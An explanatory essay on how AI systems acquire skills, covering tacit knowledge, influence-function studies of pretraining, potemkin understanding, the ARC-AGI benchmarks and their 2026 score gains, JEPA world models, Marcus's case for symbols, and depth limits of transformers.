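An apprentice plumber can memorise a manual on soldering and still ruin the first joint. The apprentice knows that the pipe must be hot enough to melt the solder, but does not know how to heat it without burning the flux. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle drew this distinction between knowing that and knowing how in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He rejected the view that every skill is a set of rules in the head. People can apply a rule well or badly, so on that view they would need a further rule for applying it, then another for applying that one, and could never act.

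The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi added that people often cannot put their skills into words, writing that "we can know more than we can tell". A cyclist stays upright by steering towards the side on which the bicycle is falling. The turn needed becomes gentler with the square of the speed, so a cyclist going twice as fast should turn a quarter as sharply. Few cyclists know this rule, and learning it would not keep a beginner upright.

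Some critics think that language models have descriptions of skills without the skills themselves, because text mostly contains what people could put into words. On this view, letting a model save notes would not solve the problem, because a written guide helps only a system that already knows how to follow one.

But text also contains the products of skills. Grammar is tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense, since native speakers cannot state most of the rules they follow, yet models learned to write grammatically from billions of example sentences. The criticism is more plausible for skills whose products rarely appear in text.

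### What a model draws on when it calculates

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the training documents behind a model's answers. The direct way to measure a document's effect would be to remove it, train the model again and compare the results, which is far too expensive. They used influence functions, which estimate the effect from the finished model:

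influence = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L.

Here ∇L is the gradient of the model's error on the document, and ∇f is the gradient of the log-probability that the model gives to its answer. H describes how the total training error curves as the weights change.

For example, suppose a model has a single weight, which stores the average of 100 numbers. If the average is 10 and one of the numbers is 30, that number's influence on the weight is 30 − 10 = 20. The formula divides this by 100 and predicts that removing the number would lower the weight from 10 to 9.8. The exact value is 9.798.

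Ruis and colleagues applied a version of this to two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 reasoning questions, such as the value of (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line through two points. For each answer, the researchers ranked the same 5 million pretraining documents by influence.

For the factual questions, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% of the time with the larger one. For the reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. The influential documents for these questions showed how to do the calculation. The top 100 documents included one with the formula or a program for computing a slope on 16 of the 20 slope questions for the smaller model and on all 20 for the larger one. The same documents also tended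 to influence the answers to every question of one type, whatever the numbers, whereas the answer to each factual question depended on its own documents.

So a model can learn at least some procedures from text. After training on code that applies the slope formula, it can compute slopes for points that weren't in its training data. Code seems particularly useful, since the programming site StackExchange supplied ten times as many of the most influential documents as chance would predict.

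The study sampled only 5 million documents, a small part of the pretraining data, so the rest might include answers that the models simply retrieved. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, because the sample did contain the answers to many of the arithmetic steps, and these did not rank high. The study also included only tasks that a model already got right at least 80% of the time, so its results show where a skill comes from when a model has it, but not how often a model lacks one.

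*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) takes the idea further by training language models on abstract, structured data that contains procedures but no facts, before training them on ordinary language, code or mathematics. This first stage improved the later pretraining in several fields and at several model sizes. The concern behind the method is that models learn facts and skills entangled with each other, and so rely on surface cues when they should follow a procedure. Karpathy wants a "cognitive core" for the same reason, but he would remove facts from a trained model instead of teaching the skills first.

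### Correct definitions and faulty use

A teacher who hears a pupil define a haiku correctly usually concludes that the pupil understands haiku. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this inference is sound for people but may not be for machines. People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define it wrongly and also write wrong poems, so a few well-chosen questions reveal the mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set of questions a keystone. If a model can misunderstand the concept in a way no person would, it can answer the keystone questions correctly without understanding the concept. They call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages in the Russian story.

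"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports a test in which seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. Each model was then tested on the concepts it had defined correctly. The models failed 40% of the time at producing an example under given constraints, and also 40% of the time at editing one. They misjudged whether an example fitted the concept a little over a quarter of the time, compared with half for guessing. GPT-4o, for instance, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that broke it, and then recognized that they did not rhyme.

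A further test measured how much models contradict themselves. Each model produced an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, then judged its own work in a separate query. On a scale where lower is better and 1 means no better than guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61. o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which write out long reasoning, did far better, scoring 0.03 and 0.04. Yet DeepSeek-R1 failed 52% of the editing tasks, tied for the worst result among the seven models in the main test. Reasoning at length made models more consistent but did not reliably make them better at using a concept.

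It is less certain how much of this is peculiar to machines. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that people would not make these errors, but they support this with examples rather than a measured human error rate. Part of the test required spotting psychological biases in Reddit posts, and many people who can define the sunk cost fallacy would probably miss it in a stranger's account of a quarrel.

Anthropic's 2025 circuit-tracing research found the opposite mismatch, in which a model had a working skill but described it wrongly. The researchers traced the internal steps Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. One pathway approximated the sum, another computed the last digit exactly from the 6 and the 9, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and adding the tens.

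The model learned to add by whatever method reduced its training error, and it learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, so its explanation need not match its method. Like Polanyi's cyclist, it had a skill that it could not accurately describe. The result is a good reason to distrust a model's account of its own methods, but it is also evidence against the claim that models have only descriptions of skills and not the skills themselves.

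All the models in these two studies date from 2024 and early 2025. The newest systems can use the mathematical concepts they define, because a proof checker would have rejected the 2026 proofs at the first misuse of a definition. This is little evidence that they can use concepts such as the sunk cost fallacy, which no program can check. Greater capability alone may not stop models from misdescribing how they do arithmetic, because stronger models still learn to explain it from human explanations. An agent that does arithmetic by running code at least leaves an accurate record of its method.

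### Intelligence as efficient learning

A system can have many skills and still be slow to acquire another. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, based a definition of intelligence on this point in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that skill at a task is a poor measure because a developer can produce any level of skill by building the answers into the program or by supplying unlimited practice. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI* summarises his alternative as "skill-acquisition efficiency on unknown tasks". In outline, his formula takes how far a system had to generalise to reach a skill and divides it by the information the system started with (its priors) plus the information its experience supplied.

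Driving shows how much the result depends on what counts as a prior. At 30 miles an hour, Waymo's 200 million miles on real roads take about 6.7 million hours, more than 130,000 times the 50 hours in which the Transformer writer learned to drive. But a sixteen-year-old learner has already spent some 82,000 waking hours seeing, moving about and guessing what other people will do. If all of that counts as experience, the ratio falls to about 80. Even this ratio slightly overstates the teenager's advantage, because Waymo's cars kept driving long after they could match a beginner, and a commercial robotaxi has to be much safer than a new driver.

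Sample efficiency is the ability to learn from little data. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* (Second Thoughts, August 2025) suggests that the term may lump together several abilities, such as learning to drive, finding the trick in a mathematical problem and settling into a new job. It also questions whether language models learn new ideas from examples in their context window. The examples may only remind a model of something it learned in pretraining, since a model that really learned from examples should be able to solve Chollet's puzzles.

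Those puzzles make up the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC-AGI. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles rely only on ideas people acquire very early, such as objects and symmetry. The first set appeared in 2019, and a harder one, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. In its review of that year, ARC Prize (2025) put the best commercial model at 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4% on the same set and 97.5% on the original (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026), so the essayist's argument from failure at the puzzles no longer works.

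However, the scores may overstate how efficiently the models learned. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened, by design or by accident. As evidence, it cites a reasoning trace in which Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' own colour code (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt had mentioned neither the code nor the test. In Chollet's terms, a model trained this way has a great deal of experience before it sees its first test puzzle, so it learns less efficiently than its score suggests.

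CompressARC, a program with only 76,000 weights, is at the other extreme. It has no pretraining and starts from random weights, training only on the puzzle it is solving. It solved 20% of an ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on one consumer graphics card. This is very efficient learning given how little it started with. But Chollet's definition also requires a wide range of tasks, and CompressARC can solve only grid puzzles.

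### Games without instructions

The third version of the test, released in March 2026, replaced fixed puzzles with 135 small video games. The ARC Prize Foundation describes them in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can use at most five keys, an undo command and clicks on cells. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The player has to explore, work out how the game responds, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to do it. An easy first level introduces the mechanics, and later levels combine them.

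The designers tried to make prior knowledge useless. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols such as keys. To check that two games were different, they asked whether one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs. They also kept 110 of the 135 games private and made these unlike the public ones, so that practice on the public games would help less.

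For each game, the benchmark's developers invited ten members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco. They kept the game only if at least two of the ten completed every level at the first attempt. The launch slogan was that humans score 100%, which ARC Prize (2026) set beside a figure of 0.26% for frontier AI. The 100% therefore means that at least some people can finish each game, not that a typical person finishes them all.

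The score is higher for systems that learn from fewer actions. If a person completes a level in h actions and the AI system takes a, the system scores (h/a)² for that level, with a small allowance for beating the person. A system that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Thinking between moves does not lower the score. Later levels count for more, so in a game of five levels the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. A system that completed only the first level of every game, taking 3.7 times as many actions as the person, would score about 0.5%.

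The best AI models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in spring 2026. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* listed Gemini 3.1 Pro first at launch, with 0.37%. The benchmark's human baseline was originally the second-best of ten players. The ARC Prize Foundation later changed it to roughly the median of the players who completed the level, and its April paper listed Claude Opus 4.6 first, with 0.50%.

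ARC Prize staff used AI tools to analyze 160 replays and the models' reasoning for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, then checked the findings by hand. The models failed most often because they recognized what an action did but could not use this to work out how the game worked. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never combined the two into a plan to turn the container and then pour. Models also mistook the games for familiar ones, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted actions testing the wrong rules.

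Solving a level could also mislead the models. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of another game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects into matching shapes, and the model kept a version of its old theory and never recovered. In a game of mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 stated the correct idea but moved on to other theories without acting on it. The failures of these 2026 models look much like those that Mancoridis and colleagues found in models a year or two older, which could state the right idea but not use it.

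### From under 1% to 100% in nine months

The scores then rose quickly. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the record was 7.8% before Claude Opus 5, which nearly quadrupled it in July. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra doubled Opus 5's score in September. The December figures below come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. A dash means none of these reports gives a score.

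| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Harness with the provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March to April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

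The two columns differ in how information is kept between moves. In the standard harness, the model decides which notes to keep. The adapter uses the provider's own memory features, which also preserve the model's hidden reasoning. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every reasoning-effort setting, including none. Without it, the score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. Keeping its earlier work seems to have helped Astra more than thinking longer about each move.

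Whether the adapter is fair depends on what the test is for. The foundation originally wanted no special software in its official scores, because people take the test without any. It had also seen that hand-made strategies can prove little. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at zero on another. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in a dispute over the GPT-5.6 Sol scores, Chollet objected to software "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but accepted general settings that every customer can use. By that rule the adapter is legitimate, and a memory that works for any long task is closer to a real improvement in the system than to a trick.

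ARC Prize also reported that GPT-6 Astra invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, what each control did and which moves it planned next. In a separate trial where it could run code, it wrote small programs for individual games. For a maze with guards, it started with a route-finding program, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. Models six months earlier had been unable to turn single observations into rules, but Astra did this and then tested the rules.

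The most surprising result was that Astra, in a run with the adapter, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline is the median for only those people who completed the level. ARC Prize had expected that even an AI system that completed the games would need substantially more exploration than a person, and that this difference would persist. According to ARC Prize, frontier models now either fail to grasp a game or play it with about human efficiency.

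Astra was efficient only in the number of actions it took, which is what the test measures. Its best adapter run cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, whereas the foundation paid people about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. The foundation deliberately used the number of actions as a single measure of data, time, computing power and risk. That makes sense when each action is expensive or dangerous, but less sense when thinking uses most of the resources.

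Training aimed at the test is another possible explanation for the rise. Developers knew the format from the public games and could have generated similar ones, as ARC Prize suspects they did with the earlier puzzles. The private games are harder to prepare for, and the foundation reports no sign that Astra was trained this way. Still, Chollet's definition takes into account how much experience went into a skill, and only the developer knows that.

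### What the games leave out

When the test was new, Chollet said that any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. ARC Prize kept to this in September and called Astra a "step-function change". It also kept to its statement at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and a narrow format, every level has a definite end, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect.

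The result weakens one of the foundation's earlier claims. In its 2025 review, ARC Prize held that AI systems could reliably automate a task when the model had enough knowledge of the field and the task gave a checkable signal of success. It found the first condition strange, since people can reason about things they know nothing about. Prior knowledge is of almost no use in the games, and Astra mastered them anyway, so the dependence on knowledge is at least weaker than it was. The second condition still held, because a game clearly shows when the player has completed a level.

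Most jobs have no such signal. The Second Thoughts essay describes how a new employee browses the company's internal website to learn where things are, and asks a colleague whom to go to with questions. Nobody has written this knowledge down, partly because nobody thinks of it as knowledge. The essay, from August 2025, adds that "everything that current models do, they do in their first hour on the job". Agents now keep notes, but even the best of them passed fewer than half the assignments in the CLE Team's exam. Dividing a project among many agents may also lose some of what a person would have learned. A programmer who finishes one part of a large program understands the rest a little better, while an agent that handles one part and then discards its history passes on only the finished code.

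An agent could perhaps learn to work in an office as Astra learned a maze, by trying things and watching what happens, but the feedback would be less clear and often slower. A colleague can answer the same question differently on a bad day, and a clumsy email may do damage that comes to light only months later. Astra could also reset a level, whereas an employee cannot undo offending a client. An agent that learns efficiently from clear and immediate feedback will not necessarily learn efficiently under these conditions. It is hard to say whether doing so requires a new idea or only more of the right practice, since ARC Prize also expected its games to require new ideas, and developers were solving them within six months.

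The test deliberately leaves out physical skill. Its games wait for each move, however long the model takes, because the designers wanted to test reasoning and not reflexes, whereas a falling cyclist has only a fraction of a second to react. The Second Thoughts essay attributes machines' difficulty with physical skills to Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are easy for people are hard for machines. Evolution improved balance, grip and sight over a very long time but did not improve the ability to multiply large numbers, so programmers could surpass people at multiplication with crude methods. If that is right, a teenager's quick progress in learning to drive owes much to a prior that no developer has yet copied, and a robot must make up the difference with practice that is slow and sometimes dangerous.

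ARC Prize plans to release its next test, ARC-AGI-4, in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require a new idea and not just the use of known ones. This departs from the foundation's principle that its tests should be easy for people and hard for AI, because inventing something is hard for people too. Chollet once said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. That point may be close for short, self-contained puzzles on a screen, but a plumber's first soldered joint and a new employee's first month of work would still qualify as such tasks.

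## Architecture: whether the network itself must change

A robot that could simulate a movement before making it would need less slow and risky practice. LeCun thinks today's leading systems are poor at such simulation because developers train them to predict raw data, such as words and pixels, instead of abstract states of the world. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks lack symbols, meaning variables and rules that work for any value of those variables. Complexity theorists have proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot carry out certain calculations in one pass. A person can accept one of these criticisms and reject the others. LeCun's own robot systems, for example, consist almost entirely of transformers, though people often merge the three criticisms into the claim that transformers are a dead end.

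### Predicting the next state instead of the next image

A world model is an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, especially after one's own actions. The obvious way to train one is to have a network predict the next video frame from the current frame and an action. But much of the next frame is unpredictable. Suppose a ball rolls past a tree, and a leaf will flutter one pixel to the left (−1) or to the right (+1) with equal probability. A network that minimises squared error does best by predicting 0, a position the leaf never takes, and its average squared error on the leaf never falls below 1, however long it trains. A real frame contains thousands of such details, and their combined error can outweigh the error on the ball.

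A language model avoids this problem because it can give a probability to every token on a finite list, but there are too many possible next images to list. Video generators do not need such a list because they learn to produce one plausible frame at a time, though they still have to learn what leaves look like.

LeCun's alternative, which he proposed in 2022, is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an input. One step of training goes like this:

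1. An encoder E turns the current observation oₜ into an embedding, zₜ = E(oₜ).
2. A predictor P takes this embedding and an action aₜ and predicts the next embedding, ẑₜ₊₁ = P(zₜ, aₜ).
3. The encoder turns the observation that actually followed into its own embedding, zₜ₊₁ = E(oₜ₊₁).
4. The error is the squared distance between the two, ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖², and gradient descent adjusts E and P to reduce it.

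The model never reconstructs the image, so the encoder can reduce the error by leaving the leaf out of the embedding. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) describes a robot planner of this kind, whose encoder is meant to keep only what affects the next state.

### Why the training can collapse

An encoder that can leave out irrelevant details, such as a leaf, can also leave out important ones, such as the ball. If it gives every image the same embedding, the predictor can always output that embedding, and the error is exactly zero even though the embedding carries no information about the image. Researchers call this collapse.

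*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) reviews the usual remedies for collapse. One is to freeze an encoder already trained for another purpose. A frozen encoder cannot collapse, but the predictor is limited to the information that encoder records. Another is to compute the targets in step 3 with a second copy of the encoder, whose weights are a slow running average of the main encoder's and receive no gradient. This often works, but it has little theoretical support because the training no longer minimises a well-defined quantity.

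Maes and colleagues add a penalty instead:

error = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z).

Z is a batch of embeddings, and λ, usually 0.1, sets the strength of the penalty. SIGReg projects the embeddings onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far the distribution along each one is from a bell curve. A theorem guarantees that if the distribution matches in every direction, the embeddings as a whole form a bell curve in all dimensions. A collapsed encoder would produce a single spike in every direction and incur a large penalty. Developers tune only λ, while the closest earlier method has six settings to tune.

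The resulting model has 15 million weights and trains on one graphics card in a few hours. Its success rate at pushing a block into position was 18% higher than that earlier method's. It did worse than both of its main rivals on the easiest test, moving between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suspect that the penalty forces the embeddings to spread out in every direction when there is very little to record.

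They also measured the model's surprise, meaning the gap between its prediction and what followed. It rose sharply when an object jumped to a random place, but not significantly when an object changed colour. An encoder that keeps what helps prediction will not always keep what a task needs. Low sensitivity to colour is sensible for pushing blocks, but it would be a serious problem for a robot that sorts red parts from green ones.

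### Planning with an abstract model

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, tested the idea on real robots at Meta. They first trained an encoder with a billion weights on more than a million hours of internet video, by hiding parts of each clip and predicting the embeddings of the hidden parts. Such video comes without any record of actions. So they froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, with about 300 million weights, on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm, which included its movements. To plan, the system receives a picture of the goal, encodes it, and then repeats a loop:

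1. It samples 800 possible actions at random.
2. The predictor computes the embedding that each would lead to.
3. The program keeps the actions that end closest to the goal's embedding and samples new ones around them. It does this ten times.
4. The robot carries out the best action, the camera takes a new picture, and the loop starts again.

The team compared the new predictor with Octo, a model that learned to copy demonstrations. Octo had pretrained on over a million robot trajectories, while the predictor had trained on 23,000. Both models controlled robot arms in two laboratories that were absent from the training data, with ten attempts per task in each laboratory.

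| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

For the last two tasks, people also supplied pictures of the intermediate stages, showing the object in the gripper and then near its destination, so a person had already worked out the order of the steps. Assran and colleagues say that the system would need to plan further ahead to manage without these pictures. They say this is hard because errors accumulate when the predictor runs on its own predictions, and because the number of possible plans grows exponentially. A pick-and-place trial took up to 18 steps, and with only ten options at each step, there would be 10¹⁸ possible plans. The researchers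 also had to try several camera positions by hand before one worked well.

A second comparison bears more directly on LeCun's claim. Cosmos is a video-generating model with 7 billion weights, trained on 20 million hours of video. The team fine-tuned it on the same robot recordings and planned with it in the same way, on the same graphics card. Cosmos never picked up and placed an object, while V-JEPA 2 succeeded 80% of the time with cups and 50% with boxes in that laboratory. Cosmos took four minutes to choose an action from 800 candidates and V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to choose from 8,000, so V-JEPA 2 was about 150 times as fast per candidate.

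This is the best evidence that abstract prediction beats pixel prediction, since the winner was trained on a twentieth as much video. The comparison is still not clean, because Assran and colleagues adapted Cosmos themselves, knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with it, and gave it a tenth as many candidates because it was slow. The result does not count against transformers, since the encoder and predictor of V-JEPA 2 are both transformers. Maes and colleagues got competitive results after replacing their transformer encoder with an older type of image network. LeCun mainly wants to change the training target.

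The planning problem is also older than JEPA. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Brodsky, in *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, that AI has used world models since the 1950s, and that researchers have known since the 1960s that a single uniform model makes planning intractable. People plan a holiday at many levels, from booking a flight down to pressing a key, instead of choosing 800 million muscle movements in advance. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* moves toward planning at several levels by having a model like the one Maes and colleagues built choose between whole skills instead of single movements.

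### What AMI Labs has published

LeCun left Meta in December 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which raised more than a billion dollars in 2026, according to 蒋's Chinese overview of the field, *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (2026). On its website (AMI Labs), the company promises world models that predict in representation space and ignore unpredictable details, with uses in industrial control, robotics and healthcare. In September 2026 its co-founder Michael Rabbat said the company was still researching and building, and gave no product plans or dates, according to Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*.

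Its founders do publish research, including *Counterfactual World Models* (2026), by Randall Balestriero, Kerda Varaku and LeCun. Playtech's *O metodă inspirată de o idee veche de 300 de ani* lists AMI Labs as an affiliation of Balestriero and LeCun. The paper addresses a weakness of JEPA that the leaf example hints at. A model that minimises squared error predicts the average outcome, and JEPA avoids this only for details that the encoder drops. If something important is uncertain, such as how slippery a floor is, the model still predicts a floor of average slipperiness.

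The proposed fix is to reuse the model's prediction error. HeadTopics' *Counterfactual World Models Enable Zero-Shot Physics Inference for Robots* gives the example of a boat crossing a river with a hidden current. The model predicts where the boat will end up after steering left, but the boat lands two metres further downstream. To estimate where it would have landed after steering right, the system adds the same two metres to the model's prediction for steering right.

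This is exact if the effects of steering and current add up. Usually they also interact, because a turned hull catches more of the current. But over a short time t, the separate effects grow in proportion to t and the interaction in proportion to t². If the current moves the boat half a metre in one second, the interaction might add 0.1 metres, or 20% as much. In a tenth of a second, the current would then move it 5 centimetres and the interaction would add 0.1 centimetres, or 2%. For smooth physical systems, *Counterfactual World Models* proves that no method can guarantee a better rate of improvement from ordinary data, in which nobody tries two actions under the same disturbance. The proof doesn't cover a boat hitting a rock, because a collision is not smooth.

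The method works for any model that predicts the average next state, so its success would not show that JEPA is better than its rivals. The experiments added a small new predictor to unchanged encoders from outside the JEPA line (DINOv2 and MAE). By late 2026, AMI Labs had a promising technique for robots but had shown nothing about the long office tasks on which current systems are unreliable. Transformer reports that advocates of world models suspect a better grasp of cause and effect would help with those tasks too.

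### How much abstraction, and how much video

LeCun also told a 2025 summit in Paris that a four-year-old, after about 16,000 waking hours, has taken in as much data through vision as the largest language models get from text that would take a person half a million years to read. Brodsky quotes his conclusion: "We're never going to get to human-level intelligence by just training on text."

The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. V-JEPA 2 has trained on over 60 times as many hours of video as a four-year-old has been awake, but it cannot do most of what a four-year-old can, so a lack of video is not the whole problem. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the reasoning behind JEPA. If a good encoder should discard most of what a camera records, the raw amount of data is a poor measure of how much there is to learn from it. Blind children reach ordinary intelligence without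 any visual data, which suggests that the amount of video matters less than LeCun implies, though he cites touch as another source of data.

Rival designs retain more visual detail. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduces a transformer that generates images, 3D scenes and up to a minute of video, and performs better with more training compute. PAN 2, from a university in Abu Dhabi, takes an intermediate approach. It predicts changes in an internal state and then reconstructs the observation from that state, so that people can check the prediction against what happens, according to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026).

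Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4 blurs the distinction further. Its lead researcher, Danijar Hafner, says in 蒋's overview that it learns from pixels but predicts in an abstract space. Dreamer 4 learned from recordings of people playing Minecraft, then practised inside its own world model until it could mine diamonds, which takes thousands of actions. That is a much longer task than anything V-JEPA 2 did on a robot, though a game is also a far more forgiving place to practise. Balestriero admits in the same overview that the biggest unknown is how to tell whether an abstraction is useful.

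The overview also quotes two sceptics from outside both camps. Melanie Mitchell worries that "world model" has become a label for everything that current AI lacks. Josh Tenenbaum doubts that making such models bigger will reproduce human thinking, because people switch between many models and also reason about other minds. A system can also build a world model without being designed to, as the transformers trained on Othello games and taxi routes did. The deep transformer that beat a far larger one at taxi detours was trained to predict its own next internal state. This hints that LeCun's training target could help with sequences too, but the better result may be due to the model's depth.

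### Whether a network needs symbols

A variable is a placeholder, and binding it means giving it a particular value. The rule "the output is the same as x" holds for any x, including one never seen before. Marcus's best-known illustration is a small network trained to copy binary numbers. All its training examples are even, so they end in 0. A person who saw them would copy 1111 as 1111, but the network outputs 1110.

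A simplified version shows why. Let each output digit be a weighted sum of the input digits, yᵢ = wᵢ₁x₁ + wᵢ₂x₂ + wᵢ₃x₃ + wᵢ₄x₄. The last output digit has its own four weights, so learning to copy the other digits does not affect it. Its correct answer is 0 in every training example, so training pushes the first three weights to 0. The fourth never changes, because each adjustment to it is proportional to x₄, which is always 0.

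Marcus concluded that such networks learn associations between particular values, not a rule over a variable. Babies seem to learn such rules. In a 1999 experiment by Marcus and colleagues, seven-month-olds listened for about two minutes to made-up sentences such as "ga ti ga". When they then heard sentences made of entirely new syllables, they listened longer to the ones that broke the pattern, so they had picked up something like "the third is the same as the first".

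Using the same weight at every position, yᵢ = w·xᵢ, fixes the copying network. Training on the three digits that vary sets w = 1, and the network then copies the last digit correctly. A transformer shares weights across positions in a similar way, which is one reason it can copy a name it has never seen from one part of a text to another. The example shows that a network's structure affects what it can generalise, but also that this problem can be fixed without abandoning neural networks.

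Modern models also bind symbols to new meanings in context. *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (Chang, 2026) describes an experiment in which every leading model tested gave 11 as the answer to 8 − 3 after seeing just two examples that used the minus sign for addition (7 − 4 = 11 and 5 − 2 = 7). When the examples fitted more than one rule, some models gave 23 as the answer to 15 − 8 and others gave 70.

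Their binding is not dependable, though. GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme and then failed to follow it. A and B in that scheme are variables, so GPT-4o failed at what Marcus has in mind.

Hybrid, or neurosymbolic, systems leave rule-following to ordinary software. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) paired a language model with a deduction engine that derives every consequence of a geometry problem's assumptions. When the engine could not reach a proof, the model added a point or a line to the diagram, and the engine tried again. The engine alone solved 14 of 30 olympiad problems, and the pair solved 25. AlphaProof works similarly, with a proof checker in place of the deduction engine.

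The success of such systems supports Marcus's claim that a network with exact software beats either alone at exact work. It doesn't show that the network must change, because AlphaGeometry's network is a transformer. Olympiad mathematics doesn't strictly require a separate symbolic engine either, since models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in July 2025 with proofs in ordinary prose.

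Developers no longer have to build the symbolic half by hand, because current models write and run their own programs, as GPT-6 Astra did for its maze. Marcus counts a model that calls a code interpreter as a hybrid, and so as support for his view. If calling an interpreter is enough to make a model a hybrid, the leading laboratories adopted symbolic methods some time ago, and whatever current systems still lack must be something else.

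A stricter version of the claim is still open. A program can't easily settle whether an email will offend a client, so for that kind of judgment the model must rely on its own internal bindings. If errors of the ABAB kind persist in work that nobody can turn into code, even as models grow, Marcus will have a strong case that the network itself needs variables.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

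A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that a constant-depth threshold circuit can compute anything one such pass can, assuming the precision of the network's numbers grows only slowly with the length of the input. Each component of a threshold circuit checks whether enough of its inputs are on, and constant depth means that the number of layers stays the same however long the input is. Such a circuit can do many operations in parallel but only a fixed number in sequence.

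Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and we have a list of the swaps made to the cups. We can find the ball by following it one swap at a time. A parallel method instead combines neighbouring swaps in pairs, so that 1,024 swaps become 512 rearrangements, then 256, and after ten rounds just one. Doubling the list adds one round. If a standard but unproved complexity-theory conjecture holds, no constant-depth circuit can find the ball for lists of every length, so neither can a single pass of any transformer.

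Written intermediate steps remove this limit. After each swap the model writes down where the ball is, so the next token depends only on that note and the next swap. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that the benefit depends on how many steps the model can write. It gains little if the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the input's length, but a number proportional to the length is enough for problems like the cups. If the number can grow as any fixed power of the length, the transformer can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, the usual formal meaning of "efficiently".

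A model that has to answer at once can fail at a problem that the same weights would solve with room to write, so a test that forbids written working is weak evidence of what the system can do. It is harder to draw conclusions about general intelligence, because the theorem is about inputs of unlimited length. If one layer could do one round of pairing, a network with 60 layers could follow the ball through 2⁶⁰ swaps, far more than any practical task needs. The limit matters sooner on calculations with no known shortcut, such as running an arbitrary program, where the number of steps that can each depend on the last is roughly the number of layers.

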